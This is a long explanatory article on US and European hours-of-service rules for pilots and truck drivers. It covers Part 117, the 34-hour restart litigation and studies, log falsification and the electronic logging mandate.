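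Part 117 did loosen one limit by dropping the weekly cap on flight time. American Airlines' pilots' union asked for a weekly cap, but the FAA refused because charter airlines had long operated without one. In theory, a pilot can now work six 10-hour duty periods in a week with 9 hours of flying in each, for a total of 54 flight hours, compared with 30 under the older rule. At that pace, the pilot would use up the 28-day allowance in under two weeks and then have to stop flying for about as long. Only a shorter cap would spread the hours more evenly within the 28 days.

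### The European limits

The European Union's rules, in Commission Regulation (EU) No 83/2014, have a similar structure.

| | United States (Part 117) | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 60 hours of flight duty | 60 hours of all duty |
| 14 days | no separate cap | 110 hours of all duty |
| 28 days | 190 hours of flight duty, 100 of flight time | 190 hours of all duty, 100 of flight time |
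| Year | 1,000 flight hours in any 365 days | 900 flight hours in a calendar year and 1,000 in any 12 consecutive calendar months |
| Long rest | 30 hours in every 168 | 36 hours including two local nights, no more than 168 hours after the last one |

The numbers match because the FAA based its flight-duty caps on other authorities' standards. But the European caps count all duty, including office days, which the FAA left out, so the same 60 hours leave less room for flying. Europe's 14-day cap also rules out two consecutive 60-hour weeks, which Part 117 allows. Europe kept a calendar year for its 900-hour cap and added a cap on any 12 consecutive calendar months, which limits the bunching of hours around New Year.

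The US Regional Airline Association argued that European standards were a poor model because they are partly meant to share tiring work fairly among crews. The FAA agreed that the purposes differ somewhat and said it had made its own decisions.

### Overruns, fitness and negotiated limits

Part 117 allows extensions when flights run late. If something unforeseen happens before take-off, the captain and the airline may together extend the flight duty period by up to 2 hours, but not past the 60- or 190-hour cap. They may extend it by more than 30 minutes only once before the pilot's next 30-hour rest. Once the aircraft is in the air, the crew may exceed any of these limits as much as needed to land safely. The extra hours still count towards the totals.

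A 16-hour day, which the old rules allowed at any time, is therefore still possible, but only if the pilot starts between 7 a.m. and noon, has no more than two flights and runs into an unforeseen problem.

The airline must report any overrun of more than 30 minutes to the FAA within 10 days, while air traffic and weather data are still easy to retrieve. If the cause was within the airline's control, it must also correct the problem within 30 days. Airlines therefore have a reason to blame every delay on causes outside their control. FAA's *Title 14 CFR Part 117 Flight Duty Period and Flight Time Limitation* (2026), a notice to the agency's inspectors, addresses this. The airline reports what it foresaw, but the FAA decides what it could have controlled. An airline that didn't check the forecast may not have foreseen a storm, but it could have. An airline that could have swapped in a fresh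 crew after the delay began but chose not to is also accountable for that choice.

Before each flight, every pilot must also state that they are fit for duty, and the airline may not let a pilot continue who reports being too tired. This catches some of the fatigue that hour limits miss, such as fatigue from a bad night's sleep or a long commute. But fatigue may also impair a pilot's judgement of their own fitness. The FAA lists a reduced ability to assess risk among its symptoms.

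An airline may also ask to replace the fixed limits with a fatigue risk management system, in which it monitors its crews' fatigue, collects their reports and adjusts schedules accordingly. The FAA approves such a system only if it is satisfied that the system is at least as safe as the limits it replaces. In principle this could permit almost any schedule, and the FAA mentions that an airline might justify a 30-hour duty period with extra pilots on board.

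Such a system comes closer to controlling fatigue than a limit on hours does, but it is harder for outsiders to check. The airline that wants the longer schedule gathers most of the data, and fatigue-related accidents are so rare that it would take a long time to prove two schedules equally safe. The NTSB supports using these systems alongside fixed limits, but not in place of them.

### Why cargo pilots are exempt

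The 2010 proposal covered cargo airlines, but the final rule left them out. Cargo carriers had argued that a cargo crash would mainly destroy property, while a passenger crash could kill hundreds. They also said that night flying and long trips around the world were normal in their business, that their pilots flew fewer total hours, and that they had spent millions of dollars on good sleeping rooms where crews could rest while workers sorted the freight.

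Pilots' unions answered that fatigue does not depend on whether a plane carries passengers or cargo. The NTSB agreed that science could not support letting some groups of pilots work longer hours than others. The FAA did not dispute the science, and had itself called the causes of fatigue universal, but it objected to the cost of extending the rule to cargo. By its own estimates, the extension would have had to prevent between 9 and 15 fatal crashes for the benefits to match the cost.

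The FAA did not apply the same test to passenger flights. Its central estimate for them was $376 million in benefits and $390 million in costs, and it relied on unquantified benefits to make up the difference. The shortfall for cargo was far larger, so the distinction is defensible, but it is based on how many people a crash would kill rather than how likely a tired pilot is to crash.

The Independent Pilots Association, which represents more than 2,600 UPS pilots, asked a federal appeals court to bring cargo crews under Part 117 (AeroSafety World, 2012). The FAA published another analysis of the rule's costs and benefits in December 2014, but cargo airlines remain exempt. They may opt in, but not for individual flights. Those that don't opt in still follow the older calendar-month rules on domestic routes (eCFR).

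## The 34-hour restart

A truck driver who spends 34 consecutive hours off duty may set the weekly total back to zero. The driver in the earlier example, who had run out of hours, would have gotten all 70 back instead of 10.

The restart is optional, and many drivers use it without noticing. Anyone who stops on Friday evening and returns on Monday morning has been off for more than 34 hours and starts the week with a full allowance. But for drivers who work close to the cap, the restart raises the hours they can work in the long run by as much as a third. Airline pilots have no equivalent, since their 30-hour weekly rest does not reset their running totals.

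### How the restart raises weekly hours

Suppose a driver starts at 6 a.m. on Monday and works five 14-hour shifts with 10 hours off between them. The five shifts and four rests take 110 hours, so the driver finishes at 8 p.m. on Friday, having used all 70 on-duty hours allowed. After 34 hours off, the driver can start again at 6 a.m. on Sunday. The cycle takes 144 hours, or six days.

Without a restart, the driver would have to wait until Tuesday, when the first Monday's 14 hours drop out of the eight-day count. If drivers could use the restart only once every 168 hours (seven days), this driver could begin again on Monday.

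| Rule | Time to work 70 hours and start again | Average hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| No restart | 8 days | 61 |
| One restart per 168 hours | 7 days | 70 |
| Restart at any time | 6 days | 82 |

By the same reasoning, drivers for carriers under the 60-hour cap can average about 75 hours a week with unlimited restarts, compared with 60 without them.

Only drivers who do a lot of work besides driving can reach 82 hours a week. A driver who only drives is limited to 11 hours a shift, so needs six full shifts and part of a seventh to use up 70 hours. With half-hour breaks and 10-hour rests, that takes 133 hours, and the restart brings the cycle to 167, almost exactly a week. This driver averages about 70 hours a week, and a limit of one restart per week would make almost no difference. The limit would mainly affect drivers who also spend several hours a day loading or waiting.

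### Three lawsuits, 2003 to 2009

Until 2003, truck drivers regained weekly hours only as earlier days dropped out of the count. That year's rule introduced the restart as part of a package that FMCSA expected to reduce cumulative fatigue. Three safety groups sued the agency: Public Citizen, Citizens for Reliable and Safe Highways, and Parents Against Tired Truckers.

When the court struck down the rule in 2004 over drivers' health, the judges also noted, outside the formal ruling, that the agency had not justified the extra hours of work and driving that the restart allowed. The remark showed where the next challenge might succeed.

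FMCSA kept the restart in 2005 and defended it more fully. It argued that 34 hours gives every driver time for two 8-hour sleeps with an 18-hour day between them, and gives most drivers two nights. It also cited early data in which drivers slept at least an hour more than before 2003 and did not appear to work longer on average.

Neither argument is conclusive. Two 8-hour sleeps and an 18-hour day add up to 34 hours, but for a night driver one of those sleeps may fall in the daytime. Average hours can stay the same even if a minority of drivers work much longer weeks.

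In July 2007 the same court struck down the restart again, together with the 11-hour driving limit, this time on procedural grounds. FMCSA had not let the public comment on the model behind its crash risk estimates and had not adequately explained how the model worked. The agency restored both provisions in an interim rule that December and made them final in 2008. Safety groups and the Teamsters union sued a third time, and in 2009 FMCSA settled by agreeing to reconsider the rule.

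### The 2011 conditions

After its reconsideration, FMCSA issued a new rule in December 2011 that kept the restart but added two conditions, which took effect in July 2013. Drivers could begin a restart only once every 168 hours, and each restart had to include two periods from 1 to 5 a.m.

The first condition lowered the long-run average that a driver could work from 82 hours a week to 70. A driver could still be on duty for about 81 hours in one week but would have to take extra time off in the next. FMCSA justified this with research linking long weekly hours to lost sleep, crashes and chronic illness. The agency expected the rule to affect only the small minority of drivers who regularly worked such long hours.

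FMCSA meant the second condition to improve recovery. People sleep longer and better at night, and the agency wanted drivers who worked nights and very long weeks to have two proper nights in bed. It first proposed two periods from midnight to 6 a.m., but shortened them after drivers asked for more freedom to choose when to stop and start.

The extra rest a driver needed depended on when the last shift ended. According to FMCSA, anyone who finished between 1 a.m. and 7 p.m. needed more than 34 hours off.

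| Last shift ends on Monday at | 34 hours end | Earliest return under the condition | Hours off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 a.m. | noon Tuesday | 5 a.m. Wednesday | 51 |
| 8 a.m. | 6 p.m. Tuesday | 5 a.m. Wednesday | 45 |
| Noon | 10 p.m. Tuesday | 5 a.m. Wednesday | 41 |
| 5 p.m. | 3 a.m. Wednesday | 5 a.m. Wednesday | 36 |
| 8 p.m. | 6 a.m. Wednesday | 6 a.m. Wednesday | 34 |

FMCSA claimed that day drivers always get two such periods in 34 hours. A driver who stops at 5 p.m. doesn't, because the 34 hours end at 3 a.m., but few day drivers would want to start then. The condition restricted night drivers much more. One who finished at 8 a.m. on Monday and usually started at 6 p.m. could previously have returned on Tuesday evening. Under the condition, the driver had to either start at 5 a.m. on Wednesday, which meant switching to day work, or wait until Wednesday evening, 58 hours after stopping.

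The periods followed the time zone of the driver's home terminal, so for a New York driver resting in California, they ran from 10 p.m. to 2 a.m. local time. This suits a driver whose body clock is still on New York time, but not one who has adjusted to California.

### The laboratory studies

FMCSA's evidence for the night condition came largely from two experiments it sponsored at Washington State University. *Investigation into Motor Carrier Practices* (Van Dongen and Belenky, 2010) describes the first, in which 27 healthy people aged 22 to 39 lived in a laboratory for two weeks. They worked five 14-hour shifts, took 34 hours off and then worked five more. The researchers randomly assigned 14 people to day shifts and 13 to night shifts. Both groups had 10 hours in bed between shifts and 20 during the restart.

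Four times a shift, each person drove a simulator for 40 minutes and took a 10-minute reaction test before and after each drive. The main measure was the number of lapses, or responses that took longer than half a second. The day workers had about as many lapses after the restart as before it, while the night workers had significantly more. The night workers also reacted more slowly and steered less steadily as each night went on, but they rated themselves slightly less sleepy after the restart.

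Since both groups spent the same time in bed, the difference probably came from when they slept. Night workers go to bed as their body clocks are making them more alert, and on average they sleep no more than about five hours, so they reach the restart with a larger sleep debt than day workers. The restart also helps them less. A day worker's 34 hours begin in the evening, end on the second morning and include two full nights' sleep. In the experiment, the night workers' 34 hours began and ended with a five-hour nap and included only one night. They then had to return to working against their body clocks.

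According to Van Dongen and Belenky, exposure to daylight keeps even most permanent night workers from adapting fully to their schedule. A reset based only on the length of the rest therefore gives day and night drivers the same 70 hours, although only the day drivers have recovered.

The second experiment, reported in *Duration of Restart Period Needed to Recycle with Optimal Performance* (Van Dongen, 2010), gave night workers a longer rest. Twelve healthy men worked the same night shifts but had 58 hours off between the two sets, including two nights and 30 hours in bed. Their lapses did not increase significantly after the rest, apart from a modest, temporary rise on the first shift back. Their steering recovered only partly. The men did better than the first experiment's night workers but not as well as its day workers.

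The study had 12 participants, so the lack of a significant difference does not prove that they recovered fully. The longer rest added both a day off and a second night, so the experiment cannot show whether the day or the night helped. The researchers credited the second night and argued that a rest with two nights could be shorter than 58 hours, which is plausible, but they did not test a shorter one.

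The experiments provide less support for the once-a-week limit. In the first, the day workers followed the 82-hour pattern exactly, with 70 hours of work every six days, and showed no decline. But each spent less than three hours a shift driving, slept in a quiet bedroom and did this for only two weeks. FMCSA's case for the limit was mostly about the effects of working such hours for months or years, which a two-week experiment cannot test.

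Heavy Duty Trucking reported the trucking industry's objection that none of the volunteers were truck drivers. Van Dongen and Belenky had chosen healthy young people because their similar sleep patterns made an effect easier to detect, and they expected real drivers to do worse. That is reasonable for drivers who are older or have sleep disorders. But long-serving night drivers may tolerate night work unusually well, because those who don't are more likely to have left.

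A trial with working nurses gives weaker support for longer breaks. *Shift-Work Schedule Intervention for Extending Restart Breaks after Consecutive Night Shifts* compared 31-hour breaks after night shifts with extended breaks of 55 hours among 30 nurses over five months. The nurses reported less exhaustion and distress with the longer breaks, but stress hormones, a marker of inflammation and readings from a mattress sleep sensor showed no benefit. The researchers did not randomly assign the nurses to schedules, and the nurses knew which schedule they were on, which could have affected their ratings.

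### The 2013 field study

Congress also asked for a study of drivers on real routes. Between January and July 2013, Sparrow and colleagues followed 106 truck drivers through two work periods and the restart between them. They compared work periods after restarts that included one night with work periods after restarts that included two or more.

The review *Sleep, time, and space* reports that drivers averaged 2.0 lapses in each reaction test after a one-night restart, compared with 1.7 after a longer one. They also felt sleepier after the one-night restart. Total sleep during the restart was almost the same, at 8.8 and 8.9 hours per 24 hours, but drivers on one-night restarts got more of it in the daytime. The U.S. Department of Transportation added that these drivers drifted more within their lanes in the morning, afternoon and night. Anne Ferro, then head of FMCSA, took the findings as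 confirmation of the science behind the new rule.

The results fit the laboratory findings, but the difference in lapses was small, and the drivers followed their own schedules. Drivers who take one-night restarts are mostly working nights, so they may have been more tired for reasons unrelated to the restart. The researchers adjusted for the time of day of each test, which removes some of this problem but not the effects of having worked nights for months beforehand.

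### Congress suspends the conditions

*Restart Study on Track to Start This Month* (Patton, 2015) reports that the American Trucking Associations (ATA), the main industry group, urged Congress to intervene. In December 2014, less than 18 months after the conditions took effect, Congress suspended both and ordered another study. The conditions would return only if the study showed that they produced "a greater net benefit" than the old restart for operations, safety, health and fatigue.

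This reversed the burden of proof. In the lawsuits over the 2003 and 2005 rules, FMCSA had to justify giving drivers more hours, but now it had to show that taking some of them back did measurable good. The evidence was so uncertain that either was difficult to prove, so which rule survived depended largely on which one FMCSA was required to prove.

FMCSA's *Commercial Motor Vehicle (CMV) Driver Restart Study* (2015) covered 235 drivers from 95 carriers as they did their normal work for up to five months between March and September 2015. Electronic logs recorded their hours, wristbands tracked their sleep, and cameras captured safety events such as hard braking, swerving and speeding. Drivers also rated their own fatigue and took three-minute reaction tests three times a day.

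FMCSA's *Commercial Motor Vehicle Driver Restart Study* (2017), the report to Congress, gives these averages for the restarts and the work periods that followed them.

| | One night | Two nights | More than two nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts studied | 426 | 1,577 | 1,284 |
| Hours worked per 24 hours on duty days | 10.20 | 10.11 | 9.98 |
| Hours of sleep per 24 hours, work period | 6.48 | 6.59 | 6.59 |
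| Hours of sleep per 24 hours, restart | 8.86 | 8.83 | 8.32 |
| Lapses per reaction test, work period | 2.97 | 2.90 | 3.08 |
| Safety events per 100 hours of driving | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

Drivers felt slightly more tired and slept slightly less well during one-night restarts than during two-night ones. But the number of nights made no significant difference to safety events, and drivers were no slower to react after one night than after two. The time between restarts also made little difference. Drivers who took restarts less than 168 hours apart had slightly fewer lapses and had 0.36 safety events per 100 hours, compared with 0.37 for those who waited longer.

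FMCSA concluded that the study had not shown the net benefit that Congress required. The Department of Transportation's inspector general agreed, according to Overdrive's *34-hour restart study affirms less restrictive hours of service, buries 2013 regs*. The older restart rule, which does not limit how often drivers use the restart or require it to include nights, therefore remains in force.

### What the 2017 result can show

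The study gives good evidence that the restart itself helps. Drivers slept at least two hours more per day on average during restarts than during work periods, and felt less stressed. Given the study's results, the 2013 conditions probably would not have had a large effect on ordinary drivers over a few months.

The study is much weaker evidence about the drivers those conditions were meant to restrain. Its participants were on duty for 17,628 of the 26,964 days in the data and worked about 10 hours on each of those days, or roughly 46 hours a week. In the laboratory, night workers' performance declined on a schedule equivalent to 82 hours a week. Some participants may have worked far longer than the average, but most can't have been near the weekly cap. If the two conditions helped only the small minority of drivers FMCSA was targeting, averages for the whole group could easily have hidden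 the benefit.

Drivers also chose the length of their restarts, so those who recover quickly may have taken one night and exhausted drivers three. The drivers who rested longest had more lapses afterwards than those who took two nights. Longer rest is unlikely to have made them less alert, so the result probably reflects who takes long restarts, or what they do during them. Self-selection could also make one-night restarts look safer than they are.

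The researchers tried to correct for this by comparing the same driver after different restarts where possible and by adjusting for age, sleep disorders and drivers' reasons for planning a particular rest. These corrections help, but they cannot account for how tired a driver already was when deciding how long to stop. Jones reports in FleetOwner that the researchers called the small number of significant effects "unexpected".

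The safety figures also rest on few events. If driving hours were spread in proportion to restarts, one-night restarts account for about 18,000 hours of driving and roughly 60 safety events. A rough calculation from those numbers suggests the study could not rule out an increase of about a fifth. Events the camera reviewers linked to fatigue were much rarer, at most about one per 10,000 hours.

Under the test Congress had set, the study therefore gave FMCSA no basis for restoring the conditions, but it did not show that one night is enough for drivers who work nights and log hours close to the cap. A better study would recruit such drivers and randomly assign them to one-night or two-night restarts. Carriers would have to agree to rearrange their schedules, and the drivers would lose working time.

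### The arguments over the restart

FMCSA argued that drivers who regularly work very long weeks need more rest and that providing it would cost little. It estimated that the entire 2011 rule, including the new 30-minute break, would reduce productivity by 1.2 percent. Safety groups had worried about long weeks since 2003, and in 2014 they opposed the suspension because it would bring back the 82-hour week.

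The usual answer is that hardly anyone works 82 hours a week, which the 2015 data make plausible. If so, banning such weeks would also cost the industry little. The argument is a stronger objection to the night condition, which affected any night driver who needed a restart, including those who would have worked well under 82 hours.

The industry's main safety objection was about traffic. Patton (2011) reported that when FMCSA proposed the midnight-to-6 version, carriers warned it could keep a night driver off the road for up to 53 hours and then send the driver out in the morning rush. For example, a driver who finished at 1 a.m. on Monday would have had to wait until 6 a.m. on Wednesday. The final version reduced the longest wait by only about two hours. *No 'Net Benefit' Found in Controversial 34-Hour Restart Provisions* (Lockridge and Cullen, 2017) reports that concern about daytime congestion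 continued after that version took effect.

This objection is serious, because a rested driver in heavy traffic is not necessarily safer than a tired one on an empty road. The laboratory studies measured alertness but not the effect of traffic. Still, the rule did not require anyone to leave at 5 a.m. Carriers that sent drivers out then chose the earlier start over another half-day of rest, although waiting would have cost them money.

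OOIDA also opposed the conditions, arguing much as it had against the fixed 14-hour window that drivers know better than regulators when they need rest. Drivers paid by the mile also lose income when they have to spend an extra night at a truck stop, and they may not sleep much there.

The best reply is that the night workers in the first experiment felt a little less sleepy after the restart but performed worse. FMCSA cited similar evidence that drivers judge their own fatigue poorly. But this evidence weakens only the claim that drivers can tell when they have recovered. They may still know better than a regulator whether they could sleep at a particular time and place.

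### How Europe treats a short weekly rest

The European Union handles short rests differently. Under Regulation (EC) No 561/2006, a truck driver must normally take 45 consecutive hours off each week, starting no more than six 24-hour periods after the last weekly rest. In any two consecutive weeks, the driver may shorten one of these rests to as little as 24 hours, but must make up the missing time in one block by the end of the third week that follows.

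A driver who takes only 24 hours off this weekend must therefore make up 21 hours. The driver must take them in one block, added either to a later 45-hour rest, for a total of 66 hours off, or to any other rest of at least 9 hours, such as a daily rest, for a total of at least 30. Since 2020, drivers on international routes have been able to take two short weekly rests in a row while abroad, under certain conditions, but they must make up the time for both before their next full weekly rest.

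The weekly rest does not reset the driving limits of 56 hours in a week and 90 in any two consecutive weeks. A European driver can therefore average no more than 45 hours of driving a week, compared with about 70 for an American who does nothing but drive and uses the restart each time. A separate European directive limits total working time to an average of 48 hours a week.

The US and European rules differ mainly in how they treat a short rest. In the United States, 34 hours off restores a driver's whole allowance, while 33 hours restores only the hours that drop out of the rolling count. In Europe, a driver may legally rest for 33 hours but must make up 12 hours of rest later. The European rule avoids the sharp threshold and gives carriers some flexibility without letting them repeat short rests indefinitely.

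The weakness is that sleep in three weeks' time does not help a driver who is tired now. A driver could take 24 hours off after a hard week, work another full week and only then begin to make up the shortfall. The European rule also does not require the weekly rest to include particular night hours, though a rest that long often does. A driver who finishes at 8 a.m. on Saturday and takes 45 hours off returns at 5 a.m. on Monday, after the two periods from 1 to 5 a.m. that the suspended American condition would have required.

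## How paper logbooks were falsified and why electronic logs were required

Limits on truck drivers' hours depend on someone recording those hours. Until the end of 2017, most American truck drivers recorded their own hours on paper, even though the limits often cost them money, and many falsified their logs. Safety campaigners first petitioned for automatic recorders in 1986, but it took until 2015 for the government to issue a general requirement that survived in court.

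### The paper log

The Interstate Commerce Commission introduced a Driver's Daily Log in 1940, according to FMCSA's *Electronic On-Board Recorders for Hours-of-Service Compliance* (2007), and later added a grid. The grid covers 24 hours and has a row for each duty status: off duty, sleeper berth, driving, and on duty but not driving. The driver draws a line along the row for the current status and moves to another row when the status changes. The hours in the four rows must add up to 24.

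Drivers carry their logs for the previous seven days, and carriers keep them for six months. An officer at the roadside can use the driver's copies and the current day's log to check the daily limits and the 70-hour cap. But nothing connects the line drawn on a paper log to the movement of the truck, so a driver who has broken the limits can still draw a log that shows a legal day.

Judge Hamilton (2016), in *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Ass'n v. United States Department of Transportation*, gives the example of a driver who passes the 11-hour limit and does not record the extra hours as driving. Since the rows in the log must add up to 24 hours, the driver has to enter those hours as something else, and rest is the most useful choice.

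Drivers could also record other work as rest. Six hours spent waiting and unloading at a warehouse count toward the weekly cap unless the driver logs them as time in the sleeper berth. A driver who did this twice a week would gain 12 hours, more than a full day's driving. Before 2003, the false entry also let the driver work a longer day, because time off duty did not count toward the old 15-hour limit.

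Some drivers left the log blank for hours or days, then filled it in once they knew what entries would make it look legal. Others kept two logbooks, so that when they ran out of hours in one, they could show an officer the other. Each book looked consistent by itself.

Officers needed evidence from outside the log to catch this. Levinson describes how drivers handed the book out of the window and the officer read it, questioned them and compared it with databases and truck-stop receipts. If a log showed a driver asleep in Indiana at 3 a.m. but a toll receipt put the truck in Ohio at that time, the log was false. Officers could also divide the miles between two stops by the logged driving time to check whether the speed was plausible.

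Investigators could do the same at the carrier's office with delivery papers, dispatch records, expense receipts and payroll. FMCSA's *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015) still requires carriers to keep toll receipts for drivers who use paper logs, but not for those who use electronic ones. Such documents show only where a truck was at one moment. A fuel receipt can expose a false location, but it can't show whether a driver parked at a warehouse spent the afternoon sleeping or unloading.

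### How common false logs were

For *Long hours and fatigue*, Braver and colleagues (1992) interviewed 1,249 tractor-trailer drivers in Connecticut, Florida, Oklahoma and Oregon. They approached drivers at truck stops and inspection stations between December 1990 and April 1991, and 89 percent of the eligible drivers they asked took part. They relied on the drivers' own accounts of their work to decide who had broken the limits.

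In 1997 Michael Belzer and colleagues at the University of Michigan surveyed more than 800 drivers, most of them long-distance, at truck stops in the Midwest. They asked the drivers directly about false logs, and FMCSA summarised the results in the Federal Register (2000) when it proposed new hours rules.

Accident investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board also called for automatic recorders, and the Board had evidence that did not depend on confessions. In its study of 182 fatal crashes, the source of the 31 percent fatigue figure, the Board also checked whether the dead drivers had broken the hours rules.

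| What was measured | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted violations of the limits | Braver and colleagues | 73% of drivers |
| Admitted routine violations of the weekly cap | Braver and colleagues | about two-thirds |
| Admitted working more hours than logged in the past 30 days | Belzer and colleagues | 56% |
| Said logbooks were generally accurate | Belzer and colleagues | 16% |
| Violations that investigators found after fatal crashes | National Transportation Safety Board | 19% of professional drivers whose compliance they could determine |

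Belzer's 56 percent is the most direct measure of falsification, but it includes drivers who left out one hour once in a month. The 16 percent figure reflects opinion about logbooks in general and may partly come from what drivers hear at truck stops. Still, IIHS (2000) gives a similar figure from the earlier survey, in which fewer than 20 percent of drivers thought logbooks reflected the hours most drivers worked.

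Counting drivers who broke the limits also gives a much higher percentage than counting hours driven outside them. In the survey that FMCSA used for its 2003 estimate of deaths, only about 8 percent of long-haul driving hours were outside the limits. Both figures can be right if most drivers broke the rules occasionally, or by a few hours at a time.

Some drivers reported hours that were clearly too long. In Belzer's survey, a quarter had worked at least 75 hours in the previous seven days and a tenth had worked more than 90. Such totals were legal only if the driver did no driving after the seventieth hour. In a 1995 survey in New York State, McCartt and colleagues found that over a third of long-distance drivers drove more than 60 hours in a typical week. There was no restart at the time, so the 70-hour cap allowed an average of only about 61 hours a week for driving and other work combined.

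FMCSA made a similar argument from mileage. It assumed that drivers took two weeks' holiday a year, which left 351 days, or at most 3,071 hours on duty under the 70-hour cap. A driver who averaged 50 miles an hour for all of those hours, without stopping to load or refuel, would cover 153,562 miles a year. Yet the top tenth of long-haul drivers in Belzer's survey reported at least 170,000. FMCSA concluded that these drivers had far exceeded the hours limits, overestimated their mileage or counted miles that a partner had driven.

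The agency concluded from the surveys that between 40 and 75 percent of long-haul and regional drivers broke the rules in some way, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Day Two at the Hours of Service Roundtable* (2000). The ATA wanted the agency to rely instead on official audits and roadside inspections, which, Patton reports, found considerably fewer log violations.

The inspection figures are a poor guide, because an officer fooled by a false log records the driver as compliant. Surveys have a different bias. Researchers go to truck stops because long-haul drivers are easy to find there, as the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health did in 2010 when it interviewed 1,265 of them about crashes, injuries and working conditions (ISHN's *NIOSH surveys long-haul truck drivers about safety* (2016)). This misses many local drivers, who were the least likely to under-report their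 hours in Belzer's survey. But drivers have little reason to confess to violations they did not commit, so the surveys are probably closer to the truth for long-distance drivers. They suggest that most of these drivers broke the rules at least sometimes.

Drivers still commonly reported violating the limits after the 2003 rewrite, according to a later Insurance Institute survey, *Work schedules of long-distance truck drivers before and after 2004 hours-of-service rule*. Those who reported more violations were also more likely to report driving while tired. More than half of the drivers thought that automatic recorders on all large trucks would improve compliance.

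### Why drivers and carriers did it

Long-distance truckers mostly earn by the mile, and many receive nothing for time spent waiting at a warehouse. If they log that unpaid time honestly, it also uses up hours in which they could have earned money.

Suppose a driver earns 40 cents a mile, averages 55 miles an hour and spends 20 hours of an eight-day period waiting and loading. If the driver logs those hours honestly, the 70-hour cap leaves 50 hours for driving, which pays $1,100. If the driver logs them as rest, all 70 hours can be spent driving, which pays $1,540. The false log raises the driver's income by 40 percent, and the daily limits do not prevent it, since the driver needs to average only 8.75 hours of driving a day.

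The surveys found the same pressures. Braver and colleagues identified tight delivery schedules and low pay rates as main reasons for violations. In the later Insurance Institute survey, drivers reported more violations if they had unrealistic schedules, long waits to load or unload, trouble finding a legal place to stop, or a refrigerated trailer. *Motor Carrier Scheduling Practices and Their Influence on Driver Fatigue* (2002) found, in a survey of 502 drivers, that fatigue was linked to loading and unloading that took longer than expected. These are correlations, but it would be surprising if pay had no effect.

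Carriers also benefited, since a driver who logged waiting time as rest could deliver more freight. They held the documents that could expose a false log, and in 1998 the FHWA (the Federal Highway Administration, which then regulated trucking) proposed that every carrier set up a system to check logs against its business papers. In 2004 FMCSA was still trying to clarify that carriers already had a duty to verify their drivers' logs (FMCSA's *Hours of Service of Drivers; Supporting Documents* (2004)). Drivers told the agency that carriers sometimes pressed them to alter their records.

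IIHS argued that these incentives made driving too long so tempting that only electronic recorders could counterbalance them. Karen Levy, a sociologist at Cornell University, recognizes the same incentives but argues in her book *Data Driven* that recorders police the least powerful people in the industry without addressing the cause of the problem. Her objection is a good one, because a recorder makes driving time harder to falsify but doesn't raise the pay of drivers who log it honestly. But changing how the whole industry pays drivers and loads trucks would have been much harder than installing recorders, and FMCSA had no comparable power over warehouses.

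### From voluntary recorders to the 2010 rule

Carriers were the first to ask to use recorders, mainly to save time. In 1985 the government let the snack company Frito-Lay replace handwritten logs with on-board computers, and it soon gave nine other carriers the same permission. In 1986 the Insurance Institute petitioned to make recorders compulsory. The government refused, but in 1988 it allowed any carrier to use them.

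In 1995, Congress told the government to consider "automated and tamper-proof recording devices" as part of its review of the hours rules. FMCSA's 2000 proposal would have required recorders in long-haul and regional trucks, starting with carriers that had more than 50 such trucks. Congress blocked any final rule for a year, and FMCSA dropped the recorder requirement in 2003.

The agency said it could not reliably estimate the costs and benefits. Police and inspectors wanted a standard design so that they could read every device, but the proposal specified only what the devices must do. Large carriers objected to going first, because small carriers had higher crash rates and early buyers would pay the highest prices. Another concern was that others would use the data for purposes unrelated to working hours.

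A federal appeals court found the first of these reasons unconvincing. When it struck down the 2003 hours rule over drivers' health, it also criticised FMCSA for not testing recorders that carriers had been using for over 15 years. In 2007, the agency proposed requiring recorders only for carriers with repeated violations.

Under the final version, from 2010, a carrier would have to fit recorders in all its trucks for two years if a single review found violations in more than 10 percent of the records checked. FMCSA had proposed acting only after two such reviews, but decided that this would cover too few carriers. Carriers with one such review already had a crash rate 40 percent above the average. Transport Topics' *FMCSA Silent on Plans for EOBR Rule; Agency Could Restart Process Entirely* puts the number of carriers affected at about 5,700.

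### The 2011 harassment case

OOIDA and three drivers challenged the 2010 rule and won in August 2011. Their main argument relied on a 1988 law that allowed carriers to use monitoring devices to track productivity but required any rule on the devices to ensure that nobody used them to harass drivers.

The concern was that newer recorders could send data to the carrier almost instantly. A dispatcher who can see that a driver is within the 11-hour limit can also see that the driver has, say, three hours left. If the driver has stopped because of tiredness, the dispatcher can order the driver back on the road. Drivers and the Teamsters union had told FMCSA that carriers were already using live data to pressure drivers this way.

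Judge Wood (2011), in *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration*, found that the agency had barely considered the problem of harassment. The word "harass" appeared only once in the rule, in a passage listing the relevant laws. The agency's lawyer told the court that the devices would be used only to monitor productivity, although according to the rule this was not their purpose. The agency also argued that it had studied privacy, but the court replied that privacy and harassment are different.

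The judges wanted FMCSA to explain where acceptable supervision ends and harassment begins, find out how often harassment happens, and show what would prevent it. They suggested comparing carriers that used recorders with those that did not. They did not say that recorders were unlawful, and they left the other two objections, about costs and constitutional privacy, for a later case.

### The 2012 act and the 2015 rule

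FMCSA had already proposed a much wider requirement in February 2011, six months before it lost the case. In 2012, Congress ordered the agency to require electronic logs in most interstate trucks and to address harassment, privacy and confidentiality. FMCSA held public meetings, surveyed drivers and carriers about harassment, and published a revised proposal (FMCSA's *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2014)).

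The final rule of December 2015 affected an estimated 3.5 million drivers and gave them two years to comply. It let drivers stay on paper if they needed a log on no more than 8 days in any 30, if the truck was older than model year 2000, or if the truck they were driving was the vehicle being delivered. Short-haul drivers who did not have to keep detailed logs did not need an electronic device.

FMCSA predicted that the rule would prevent 1,844 crashes and save 26 lives a year, but most of the financial benefits it projected came from reduced paperwork.

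| Annual estimate, 7% discount rate | Millions of 2013 dollars |
|---|---|
| Savings on paperwork | 2,438 |
| Benefits from fewer crashes | 572 |
| Cost of new devices | 1,032 |
| Cost of complying with the hours limits | 790 |
| All costs, including training and equipment | 1,836 |

Without the paperwork savings, the costs would have been more than three times the benefits. Because the rule did not change the hours limits, the $790 million is in effect an estimate of what carriers and drivers had been saving by breaking them.

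McGuireWoods (2015) reports that the ATA called the rule "historic", while OOIDA warned that it could have the "single largest, most negative impact" of anything FMCSA had done. The ATA had been much less enthusiastic in 2000, when it wanted recorders separated from the hours proposal. Many large carriers had since installed recorders, and a general requirement would hold their smaller competitors to the same standard.

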